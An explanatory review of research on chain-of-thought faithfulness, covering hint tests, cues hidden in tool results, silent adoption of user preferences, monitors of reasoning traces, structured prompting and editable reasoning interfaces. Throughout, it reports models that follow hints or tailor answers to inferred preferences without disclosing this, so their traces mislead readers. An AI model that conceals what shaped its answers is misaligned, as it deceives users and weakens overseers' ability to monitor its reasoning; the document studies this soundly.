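A professor's opinion typed into the question is conspicuous, but in practice a model may pick up someone's preferences from an email or saved profile that it retrieved with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 prompts to see whether this difference matters. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with a cue that pointed to a liberal or a conservative outlook. The cue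 was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, that implied it, and it appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

The study checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the cue. For all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

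A low disclosure rate matters less if the model seldom follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often it does so silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60 percent of those disclose it, silent adoption is 20 percent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). This rate was also higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 points.

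The evidence that the cue influenced the answer is weaker here than in the multiple-choice test. An answer counts as following the cue if it takes the preferred side, but the model might have taken that side anyway. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. Some coincidences probably remain, and a model that ignored its tool results would have nothing to disclose. OLMo 3.1-32B, which has the largest gap, also followed tool cues relatively rarely.

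The researchers then asked a separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random tailored case above a random untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. Given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. It did almost as well without the trace, which added at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

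### Does silence make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava consider many traces that omit an influence on the answer to be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They offer two kinds of evidence for this, in addition to the disagreement between tests described earlier.

One measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, counting only traces that end in the hinted answer. With the professor hint, a small Google model, gemma-3-4b-it, reached almost 90 percent at k = 16. The researchers take this to mean that the model can report the hint's influence but often leaves it out.

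That figure overstates how often a user would learn about the professor, because a user normally reads only one trace. If each trace had an independent 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, there would be about a 90 percent chance of at least one mention in 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that the measure barely rose for some other hints, such as metadata tags, and argue that this separates true unfaithfulness from incompleteness. But if a model mentioned the tags in one trace in a thousand, the measure would still be below 2 percent after 16 traces, so the small rise may only reflect a much lower rate of the same behaviour.

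Their better evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence a hint has through the written reasoning from the influence it has directly. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the trace the model wrote without the hint and c_h the trace it wrote with it. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a trace, then:

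direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the professor's opinion but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the opinion but keeping the reasoning the model wrote under its influence. If that reasoning still makes the hinted answer more likely, the opinion affects the answer partly through the reasoning.

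The indirect effect of the professor hint was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces supposedly never mentioned the hint. For metadata tags, which state the answer, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect, as one would expect if the model copied the answer and wrote reasons to fit.

Some of the traces that supposedly left out the hint may have mentioned it, because the model that checked them found only 31 percent of the mentions that the researchers found by hand. A trace that names the professor would carry the hint openly into the new prompt, so the indirect effect would be unsurprising. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces containing none of the hint's words, and their findings held, which is some reassurance.

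*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests how a hint can shape reasoning without appearing in it. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check a claim. A hint that a professor favours C might raise the chance of a sentence supporting C from 5 to 10 percent, and enough of these nudges lead the model to answer C. The model is unlikely to mention the professor, because doing so doesn't help it solve the problem.

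To test this, the researchers took traces in which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had followed a hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first few sentences after the same question without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer. This alone doesn't show that the hint put those sentences there, because the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer, and any such trace is likely to contain sentences that favour it. They also report that the sentences that most raised the rate of hinted answers tended to be the ones whose wording the hint had made more likely, which supports their account more directly.

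If they are right, a trace that doesn't mention what influenced the answer can be part of how the model reached that answer and still mislead the reader about why the reasoning went that way. Both sides can accept this, and they disagree mainly about whether to call such a trace unfaithful.

### Influences that need written reasoning

A more practical defence of the chain of thought is that a model can hide only simple influences on its answer. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that use from the chain.

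In 2026 Dhoot repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. A simple hint states the answer. A complex one might say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it down, and then anyone can see that it used the hint.

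Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed them generally wrote out the decoding. Dhoot acknowledges that the models might have been unwilling to use the complex hints rather than unable to use them silently.

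Further tests used five kinds of puzzle. Some models could solve certain puzzles without writing anything, yet no model concealed its use of a hint more than 30 percent of the time on any kind. So models often write out reasoning they don't need, though Dhoot warns that further training could remove this habit. Models also need to write less as they improve. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply numbers such as 381 and 350, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

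This defence is convincing for someone who wants to catch a model working out a complicated plan. It helps an ordinary user much less, because a model can be swayed by the user's stated opinion without working anything out. The emails in the study by Gema and colleagues are similar. A model has to infer the preference from them, but the 11 models tested on this could usually name it correctly, and apparently they can act on it without writing the inference down.

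### Asking the model to disclose more

One remedy is to tell the model to report anything that influenced it. Mehta (2026) tested this on 11 models in December 2025 in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*. Without special instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 percent of trials. This rate cannot be compared with the disclosure rates above because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, but telling them to look for and report hints raised the rate to 100 percent.

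With the instruction, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the misleading hints 23.7 points more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none. Both that figure and the 100 percent may be too high, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", so a reply of "I see no hints" could count as a report.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4 percent of the replies were yes. Mehta interprets this as evidence that the models had deliberately left the hint out of their written reasons. The evidence is weak because the replies are post-hoc explanations. A model can reread the prompt, find the hint and answer yes whether or not the hint played any part in its original reasoning.

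Gema and colleagues had mixed results with a gentler instruction, which asked models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in disclosure between cues in tool results and cues in user messages narrowed on seven of the 15 models and widened on four. On four of the seven where it narrowed, this was mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

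It is hard to tell from a trace's text alone whether the trace is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared ways of telling faithful traces from unfaithful ones on five sets of examples. For traces from a Qwen3 model, a language model that read only the text scored between 44 and 67 percent, where guessing gives 50. A method that used the model's internal activity, which chatbot users can't access, averaged 75 percent.

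### What users of commercial products see

Most of these experiments used the full trace, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can read. In 2026, outside researchers, like ordinary users of commercial products, could read only summaries of the reasoning from the GPT and Gemini models and the newer Claude models.

Models disclose much less in their final answers than in their traces. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the 12 open-weight models had chosen the hinted option, and searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both places in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its 819 final answers.

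These percentages are rough because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so a brief answer was not a sign of concealment. Even so, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the disclosures.

A summary falls somewhere between the two. It is easier to read than a trace, whose median length ranged from about 800 to 3,800 tokens depending on the model. But a trace may mention a hint in only one sentence, which a summary of the main argument could easily leave out. Even an accurate summary can't reveal an influence that the trace never mentioned. If a user tells a chatbot that she thinks the answer is C, and the summary doesn't mention her opinion, the opinion may have had no effect, the model may have followed it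 without saying so in the trace, or the summary may have left out the sentence in which the model acknowledged its influence.

She can still run part of the hint test herself by starting a new conversation and asking the question several times without giving her opinion. If the model now usually answers A, her opinion probably changed its earlier answer, whether or not the summary mentioned it.

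## Does a prescribed structure make the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model that reasons freely can write steps that have little to do with its answer. Structured prompting, in which the user prescribes the form of the reasoning, may remedy this by making the model derive its answer from the steps it writes.

The forms differ in how much they leave to the model. An instruction to work in numbered steps fixes the layout but leaves the content of each step open. Sub-questions are more specific, and for the bathroom floor they might ask for the width in feet, then the length in feet, then the product. With a checklist or rubric, a person writes the items and the model only marks each one true or false. A schema is a form with named fields, such as "width" and "area", which other software can often read. In the strictest form, the model writes a program or another set of calculations,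 and a computer runs it to get the answer.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues note in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) that people adopt checklists and schemas partly because they expect to control the result. A doctor who corrects one item on a model's diagnostic checklist expects the diagnosis to change accordingly. That will happen reliably only if the diagnosis depends on the checklist. The format can't ensure this, because the patient's details are still in the prompt and the model may base its diagnosis directly on them.

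### The route from question to answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state the requirement precisely. Let Z be the instruction, including the question, let X be the written reasoning and let Y be the answer. They call the reasoning faithful if Z affects Y only through X:

Z → X → Y

An ordinary model writes the reasoning first and then writes the answer with both the instruction and the reasoning available. The probability that it produces reasoning x and answer y, given instruction z, is therefore:

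p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z, x)

The standard requires that once the reasoning is fixed, the instruction makes no further difference to the answer:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

For example, suppose the model writes "The floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so multiply 5 by 10". It should then be just as likely to answer 50 whether or not the prompt contains a stray note reading "answer: 60". If the note makes 60 more likely while the reasoning stays the same, the model has a shortcut from Z to Y.

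A model can meet this standard even if its written reasoning doesn't fully explain its answer to the reader. The hint tests suggest that a cue can shape the reasoning without appearing in it. Reasoning consisting only of "The answer is 60" would also meet the standard, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to answer from its reasoning alone might produce reasoning like this.

An answer can also depend on the written reasoning in a different way from the one the text presents. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that a later step logically needs with the earlier steps that affect the model's prediction of it. For example, a model might guess that an area is about 50 square feet, work out the two sides, and then present 50 as their product. If the guess is what makes it write 50, the answer depends on the written reasoning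 but not on the multiplication. In tests on mathematics and questions that need several facts, the paper found that this kind of mismatch had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether answers were correct. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it uses its reasoning as presented.

### Flipping one item on a checklist

An intervention test checks for a shortcut by changing the reasoning while keeping the question the same. For example, a model might be marking a pupil's solution to the floor problem. The pupil multiplied 60 inches by 120 inches, divided by 12 and answered 600 square feet. The prompt contains three items and a rule that the solution passes if at least two are true.

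| Item | Model's checklist | Edited checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the width by the length | True | True |
| Converts square inches to square feet correctly | False | False |
| Gives the answer in a unit of area | True | False |
| Verdict that follows from the items | Pass | Fail |

The model marks two items as true and writes "pass". A researcher changes the third item to false, replaces the model's checklist with the edited one, and asks for the verdict again. If the model still writes "pass", it can't be getting its verdict by counting the items on the page. It may be judging the pupil's solution directly.

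The researcher has to flip an item that should change the verdict. Changing the second item to true would bring the total to three, and the verdict would be "pass" whether or not the model had counted. Even if flipping the third item changes the verdict, the verdict might depend only on that item, so the researcher should flip the first one too.

A model that still answers "pass" after the checklist is edited may be right to ignore the edit, since the pupil did give a unit of area and the edited checklist is wrong. But its verdict doesn't depend on the checklist, so a parent who asked why the pupil passed shouldn't accept the checklist as the reason.

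This kind of test is harder to interpret on free-form reasoning, because no rule fixes what the answer should be after an edit. The result also depends on where the edit is made. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short after each sentence and made the model answer. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had made the model much more confident. The final answer often became fixed at a single step, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. On competition mathematics, the researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in traces by the model gpt-oss-20b. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of cases when they altered numbers after that step, but in 61 percent when they kept only the text up to that step and altered numbers there. An edit near the end can therefore make the answer seem independent of the reasoning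 when it depended heavily on the first half.

### What happened to twelve models

Somov and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer, so each edit has exactly one correct result. They tested 12 open-weight models, ranging from a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to another with 235 billion. The models graded chemistry answers with a checklist (RiceChem), judged claims by answering yes-or-no questions (AVeriTeC), checked statements against a table by writing a query (TabFact), and predicted the output of short programs by tracing their variables (CRUXEval).

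Each model first produced its own structure and answer. If the structure was correct, the researchers introduced an error that changed the implied answer. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. They then put the new structure at the start of the model's reply and let the model write only the answer.

Qwen 3 8B's instructions defined the grade as the number of true checklist items. In one chemistry example, it marked seven of eight items as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, it gave 6. For another student's answer, it marked four items as true but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers replaced its checklist with the correct one, which had two true items, it gave 2.

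The table gives averages across the 12 models.

| Task | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Answer fits in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The last column requires the model to succeed twice, so Somov and colleagues are too harsh in treating the drop from the first column to the last as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A model that always counted the items but miscounted at random a fifth of the time would score 80 percent in the first column and 64 percent in the last. Counting errors alone would cause that 16-point drop. The average drop on RiceChem is about 18 points.

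The first two columns make a fairer comparison. On RiceChem their values are close, so most models probably use the checklist but often add it up incorrectly. On TabFact the answers fit the edited query more often than the model's own query, which may mean many models wrote queries they could not follow.

On CRUXEval, the largest model's answer fitted its own trace 74 percent of the time and the edited trace 17 percent of the time. Miscounting can't explain this result, but one of the paper's examples suggests another explanation. A function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives a middle value of 4 and an output of 8. If someone changes the 4 in the trace to a 7, the trace leads to 14, but the function is still in the prompt and still gives 8. A model that can run the function internally can answer correctly without the trace. Its answer and its own trace agree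 because both are right, which makes the trace look more important than it is.

Something similar may have happened on AVeriTeC, where models averaged 82 percent accuracy without a checklist. So better models can depend less on the structure, at least when the prompt contains everything they need to answer.

Models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so the doctor who corrects a mistake in the diagnostic checklist may not change the model's answer. But the researchers could test corrections only where the model had originally gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

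None of the tested models ran in reasoning mode, which the researchers switched off for the Qwen models. A model that writes a long reasoning trace before filling in a checklist could behave quite differently.

### Telling the model to use its steps

One possible explanation is that it was unclear which source the models should follow when the checklist and the question conflicted. Somov and colleagues therefore added instructions for two models. The milder version warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to give the structure priority. The stronger version told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even where it contradicted common sense. The table shows how often the answer fitted the structure both before and after the edit, with no added instruction and with each version.

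| Task | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52%, 62%, 63% | 27%, 21%, 17% |
| AVeriTeC | 31%, 31%, 21% | 26%, 28%, 35% |
| TabFact | 19%, 18%, 19% | 17%, 9%, 9% |
| CRUXEval | 30%, 30%, 30% | 22%, 25%, 25% |

Qwen gained most from the milder instruction, and the stronger one added one point. Elsewhere, the instructions often had no effect or made results worse. We can't predict from these numbers how the same instruction would affect a different model.

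Training was more effective, but its results were uneven. The researchers trained each model to prefer replies that followed the edited structure over replies that kept the original answer. Qwen's score rose from 52 to 73 percent on RiceChem, and Llama's from 22 to 34 percent on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent and its answers matched its own checklists much more often. However, its score on the combined test fell from 31 to 29 percent, so checking only whether answers matched the checklists would have made the training look much more successful than it was.

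Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, go further and write that faithfulness "cannot be prompted into existence". They measure step necessity by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. If two removals out of ten change the answer, necessity is 20 percent. They call reasoning "decorative" when it improves accuracy little and contains few necessary steps.

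One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified 100 reviews as positive or negative under two alternative prompts. Under the first, it had to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Necessity was 15.4 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the standard prompt. Under the second, it had to go through the indicators of sentiment one by one. Necessity rose from 11.9 to 20.6 percent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 percent.

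This is weak support for such a sweeping claim. The two results for the standard prompt, 14.1 and 11.9 percent, differ by more than the 1.3 points between the first alternative and its baseline, so the experiment couldn't have detected a small improvement. The replies also differed in length. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average when it had to justify them and 12.3 when it didn't. Multiplying these averages by the percentage of steps that were necessary gives roughly 2.7 necessary steps per reply in the first case and 1.7 in the second. By that count, asking for justification added about one necessary step per reply and about four unnecessary ones.

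The second prompt passed the researchers' threshold of 5 points for a meaningful change. They discount the result because accuracy fell and the model stayed well short of what they call genuine reasoning. A better reason for doubt is that a model with a weaker grasp of the review may change its answer whenever anyone disturbs the text, so confusion could explain the higher necessity.

The necessity measure can also miss reasoning that the model relied on. If a review calls a film "slow" and "dull", the model may write one sentence about each word. Either sentence is enough to show that the review is negative, so removing one doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on both. Necessity is zero even with two routes to the answer, if either can produce it alone, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact. This contradicts Basu and Chakraborty's reply that redundancy can't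 explain very low scores. They calculate that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent would require at least 1,000 independent routes. The review also stays in the prompt during the test, so the model can read it again.

Their other experiments suggest that necessity depends heavily on the task. On artificial reviews with a single cue, necessity was 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3 percent for Claude Opus. On those with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it was 28 and 35 percent. Training appears to matter too, since OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 88 percent on ordinary reviews. Their prompt experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that asking a model to defend its steps is an unreliable way to make it use them.

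### Asking sub-questions in separate contexts

An older study found that changing the prompt can have a large effect. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of breaking a question into parts. They tested one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

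One of the questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the simpler method, the model writes and answers its own sub-questions in a single reply. It asks when The Shins formed and answers 1996, asks when Paramore formed and answers 2004, and then chooses "yes".

The other method, factored decomposition, spreads the work over several calls to the model. In the first call, the model receives the whole question and lists sub-questions. Software then sends each sub-question to the model in a fresh prompt that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. If a later sub-question needs an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer before the software sends the sub-question. Once the model indicates that it has enough information, it receives the original question and all the sub-questions and answers in a final call, and chooses an option. Some interfaces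 that chain prompts together separate steps in a similar way.

The researchers tested the reasoning in three ways. They had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the later steps, then checked whether the final answer changed. They cut the reasoning short to measure how much of it the model needed before settling on its answer. They also added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

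| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one reply | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more dependence) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

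Asking for sub-questions in one reply needs no special software, and it tripled the share of answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning. So a prompt can make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning, at least for this model and this test. Some of the difference may arise because a model that rewrites the remaining steps of an ordinary chain of thought can notice the mistake and repair it. The difference was also much smaller when the researchers cut the reasoning short, which is a reason for caution.

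In the last row of the table, the user's suggestion misled the model more easily when it answered sub-questions in one reply than when it used an ordinary chain of thought. One possible explanation is that the suggestion affects the sub-answers and the model then relies on them more heavily. In that case, the answer depends more on the written reasoning, but the reasoning does not describe what influenced the answer any more faithfully.

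Separate contexts prevent that shortcut. If the user writes that she thinks the answer is "no", the model doesn't see her opinion in the call about when Paramore formed, so it can't adjust the date to suit it. The protection is incomplete because the first and last calls still include the whole prompt. The model could choose sub-questions that favour her answer in the first call, or disregard the dates in the last. The wording of a sub-question could also carry her opinion into a new context.

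Each call remains as opaque as before. The reply "Paramore was formed in 2004" doesn't show whether the model recalled the date, inferred it from something else or guessed. But a person can look up a date more easily than check a long argument, so the method makes the reasoning easier to verify even where it can't make it faithful.

Isolating the sub-questions lowers accuracy by about four points, though the method still scored higher than the 79.7 percent the model achieved with worked examples and no reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without their context, and the model sometimes repeated them and failed again. In other cases, the sub-answers supported more than one option. The model still chose one in the final call, sometimes correctly, but a reader could not tell why from the sub-answers.

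### Letting a program work out the answer

Somov and colleagues tried a more forceful approach, in which the model passed its completed checklist to a small program that worked out the final result for the model. For most combinations of model and task, this shrank the drop in their main test to less than 3 points. They conclude that much of the original drop came from the difficulty of the calculation rather than from models bypassing the structure.

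The experiment can't separate those explanations because the program both does the arithmetic and prevents the model from answering directly from the question. The model only has to copy the edited structure correctly, though some small models still struggled to do so. On RiceChem, the drop was 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B. On CRUXEval, the researchers attribute the original failure to models bypassing the trace.

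Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, make the whole of the reasoning executable. Their models write a computational graph, which is a set of values and operations with links that show which results feed into which operations. A graph for the bathroom floor could have these nodes:

- a = 10 (tiles across), b = 20 (tiles along), c = 0.5 (feet per tile)
- d = a × c = 5
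- e = b × c = 10
- f = d × e = 50

A program executes the graph and returns the last node as the answer. If someone changes c to 1, the program must return 200. Once the graph exists, nothing else in the prompt can affect the answer, so the method's design guarantees that it meets the standard of Wang and colleagues.

The researchers trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, first on example graphs and then with rewards for valid graphs, correct results and steps that matched a reference solution. On iGSM, a set of artificially generated arithmetic problems, the graphs gave the right answer 59 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent for models trained on ordinary written solutions. On ProofWriter, where the graph is a logical proof, the figures were 61 and 48 percent. But on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the graphs gave the right answer only 19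 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for models trained by reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning.

Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of the MATH problems during training and could recall written solutions. Their evidence that the models had seen the problems is good, but the format probably also contributed to the result. Competition problems often call for algebra or an argument by cases, which is awkward to express as a chain of arithmetic operations. The researchers accept that graphs suit only some kinds of reasoning, and an essay or a medical judgement would be even harder to express as a graph.

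They also trained versions that wrote their own answer after the graph, to test whether it would match the program's. Even though training rewarded agreement, the model's answer fitted the graph both before and after an edit 48 percent of the time on iGSM, 40 percent on MATH and 52 percent on ProofWriter.

The most striking failure was on GSM8k+, a set of school word problems with altered arithmetic. The prompt might define "+" to mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". For the Qwen model, executing the graph gave the correct answer in 44.3 percent of cases, but the model's written answer was correct in only 0.2 percent. In 42.0 percent of cases, the written answer matched the solution to the original problem.

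Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the original answers. It could equally have worked through its graph with ordinary arithmetic and ignored the new definitions, in which case its answer did come from the graph. Either way, anyone using this system should take the program's answer instead of the model's.

A stray note could still influence the graph, just as it could influence the width and length entered on a form from which a program calculates an area. In their arithmetic training examples, the researchers required the last node to be an operation, so that a graph could not just contain the answer as a fixed value. But a model that had copied 60 from the note could still meet this requirement by multiplying 60 by 1.

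### Hiding the question from the answer

CASE, a method from Wang and colleagues, is designed to make the answer depend on the written reasoning while keeping that reasoning in ordinary language. It combines special training with a change to how the model works when it writes the answer.

The training uses four kinds of examples. The first is an ordinary question with sound reasoning and the right answer. The second pairs the same question with reasoning that leads to a different answer, so the model learns to change its answer when the reasoning changes. The third adds a misleading sentence to the question, such as a claim that an MIT professor believes a wrong option, but keeps the same reasoning and right answer. The fourth removes the question and keeps the reasoning and answer. The last three kinds train the model only on the answer, so that it doesn't learn to write false reasoning.

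The second part concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens as it writes each new one. A mask can set the attention weight of chosen tokens to zero. CASE lets the model read the question while it writes the reasoning, then masks the question while the model writes the answer. On multiple-choice tasks, the options remain visible because the model needs them to match each letter to its option.

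Wang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. On easy science questions, giving Llama 3.1 8B a different question with the same reasoning changed 35.8 percent of the original model's answers and 0.2 percent of answers with CASE. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 4.2 percent of the original model's answers and 63.6 percent with CASE. Accuracy rose slightly with CASE, from 92.2 to 94.4 percent.

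Most of the answers' dependence on the written reasoning came from the mask. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 7.8 percent of answers with the training alone and 61.0 percent with the mask alone. But this result is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. When the mask hides the question and dots replace the reasoning, the model has little left except the options, so we would expect its answer to change.

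CASE worked less well on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. A model can't judge a claim without access to it, so the researchers masked only 80 percent of the question. Swapping the question then changed 48.0 percent of Llama's answers, up from 38.2 percent in the original model, and 36.6 percent of Qwen's, up from 19.8 percent.

With the whole question masked, Llama's figure rose to 65.0 percent, even though the model could no longer access the question and the words of the reasoning hadn't changed. Random variation in the model's replies may account for some of this. The rest must come from the model's internal representation of the reasoning, which it forms while the question is still available. The same sentence can have a different internal representation after a different question, and the mask doesn't remove that information.

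Wang and colleagues' definition counts an influence of this kind as part of the reasoning, but a person reading the output can see only the words. The researchers also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the written reasoning and the options. On the easy science questions, accuracy was 93.8 percent instead of 94.4, but this method scored worse on three of their four measures of faithfulness, so they kept the mask.

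## What do people gain when they can edit the steps?

If the interface allows it, chatbot users can change a step and see what happens to the answer. They can't mask the question as CASE does, because that requires access to the model's internals.

An interface can let people edit a model's reasoning in two ways. It can split the task into a series of calls to the model, put each output in an editable text box, and pass the box's contents to the next call. Or it can divide a single reasoning trace into steps, let the user change them, and ask the model to continue from the edited version.

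### Rewriting a review in three steps

Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, used separate calls. One of their tasks starts with blunt feedback about a presenter called Alex, who puts too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and doesn't engage his audience. The user has to turn this into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. When the researchers asked a model to do it all with one prompt, the paragraph was mostly impersonal and lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. Their chain divides the work into steps:

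1. The model receives the feedback and lists Alex's problems.
2. In a separate call for each problem, the model lists suggestions, such as using more graphics on crowded slides.
3. The model receives the problems and suggestions, and writes the paragraph.

The user can edit any of the text between steps. If she deletes "no clear structure" from the list of problems, the model won't suggest a fix for it. She can also replace a suggestion before the model writes the paragraph, reword the instructions for a step, or add, remove and reconnect steps on a flow chart.

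Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people through email lists at a large software company. Half rewrote the review, and half made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each person did their task twice, once with a chain and once with a single text box. Both interfaces used LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters. The table gives results from *AI Chains*, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Single text box | Chain | Source |
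|---|---|---|---|
| System is transparent about how it reaches its result | 3.8 | 5.4 | Participants' ratings |
| User has control | 4.5 | 6.2 | Participants' ratings |
| System helps the user think through the task | 3.6 | 6.0 | Participants' ratings |
| Repeat runs with nothing changed | 51% | 36% | Activity logs |
| Edits that refined the model's text | 41% | 77% | Activity logs |
| Edits that threw out the model's text | 45% | 18% | Activity logs |

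Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chain's 85 and 80 percent of the time.

The transparency score is a self-rating, and nobody tested whether participants could say how the system had reached a result. They had better grounds for their rating than most users do, because the flow chart shows the calls the software really makes, though not how the model gets from a call's input to its output. Nine participants said they liked how the separate steps helped them know what to expect from the model, which is useful but doesn't tell them why it wrote something.

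The logs and the blind comparisons don't depend on what participants thought of the system. In the logs, people using a chain worked more with the model's text instead of discarding it. The raters' preference is harder to interpret, because editing may have contributed little to it. The researchers had already divided the chain's task into sensible steps, and in the example about Alex this division produced a better paragraph without any edits. A group using the chain with editing switched off would have separated the effect of editing from the effect of the division.

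The comparison is also several years old. LaMDA was roughly as capable as GPT-3, and a current model could probably rewrite Alex's review well from a single prompt. The chain may therefore no longer give better results, but a user who disagrees with the list of problems still benefits from being able to change it.

### Editing a reasoning model's trace

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a continuous reasoning trace editable. Its prototype, Hippo, uses GPT-4o to divide DeepSeek-R1's trace into a tree of topics and subtopics. The user can edit, delete or regenerate any part, or add a new one. GPT-4o also looks for places where the reasoning would benefit from the user's input, such as a guess about her travel budget. At these points, the tree stops growing and Hippo prompts her for input. R1 then writes a new answer using the edited reasoning.

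Sixteen people tried Hippo and a simpler interface that displayed the trace as ordinary text. They could edit the reasoning in both, so the study measures the benefit of the tree and its questions but can't show what people gain from editing. The participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. These have no agreed answer, so the researchers collected ratings instead of measuring accuracy.

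On a seven-point scale, Hippo raised participants' sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning from 4.69 to 6.25. Their confidence in their own decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06, an increase that was only just statistically significant. Their satisfaction with the response rose from 5.50 to 6.06, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

People rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo's questions prompted them to. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one participant knew editing was possible but not where to start. With Hippo, everyone answered the questions. One person wrote that the friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the new answer evidently used this, because it included advice on what to do if the friend gaslights. But mentioning the gaslighting in the original prompt would probably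 have produced similar advice, so the main benefit may have come from a well-timed question.

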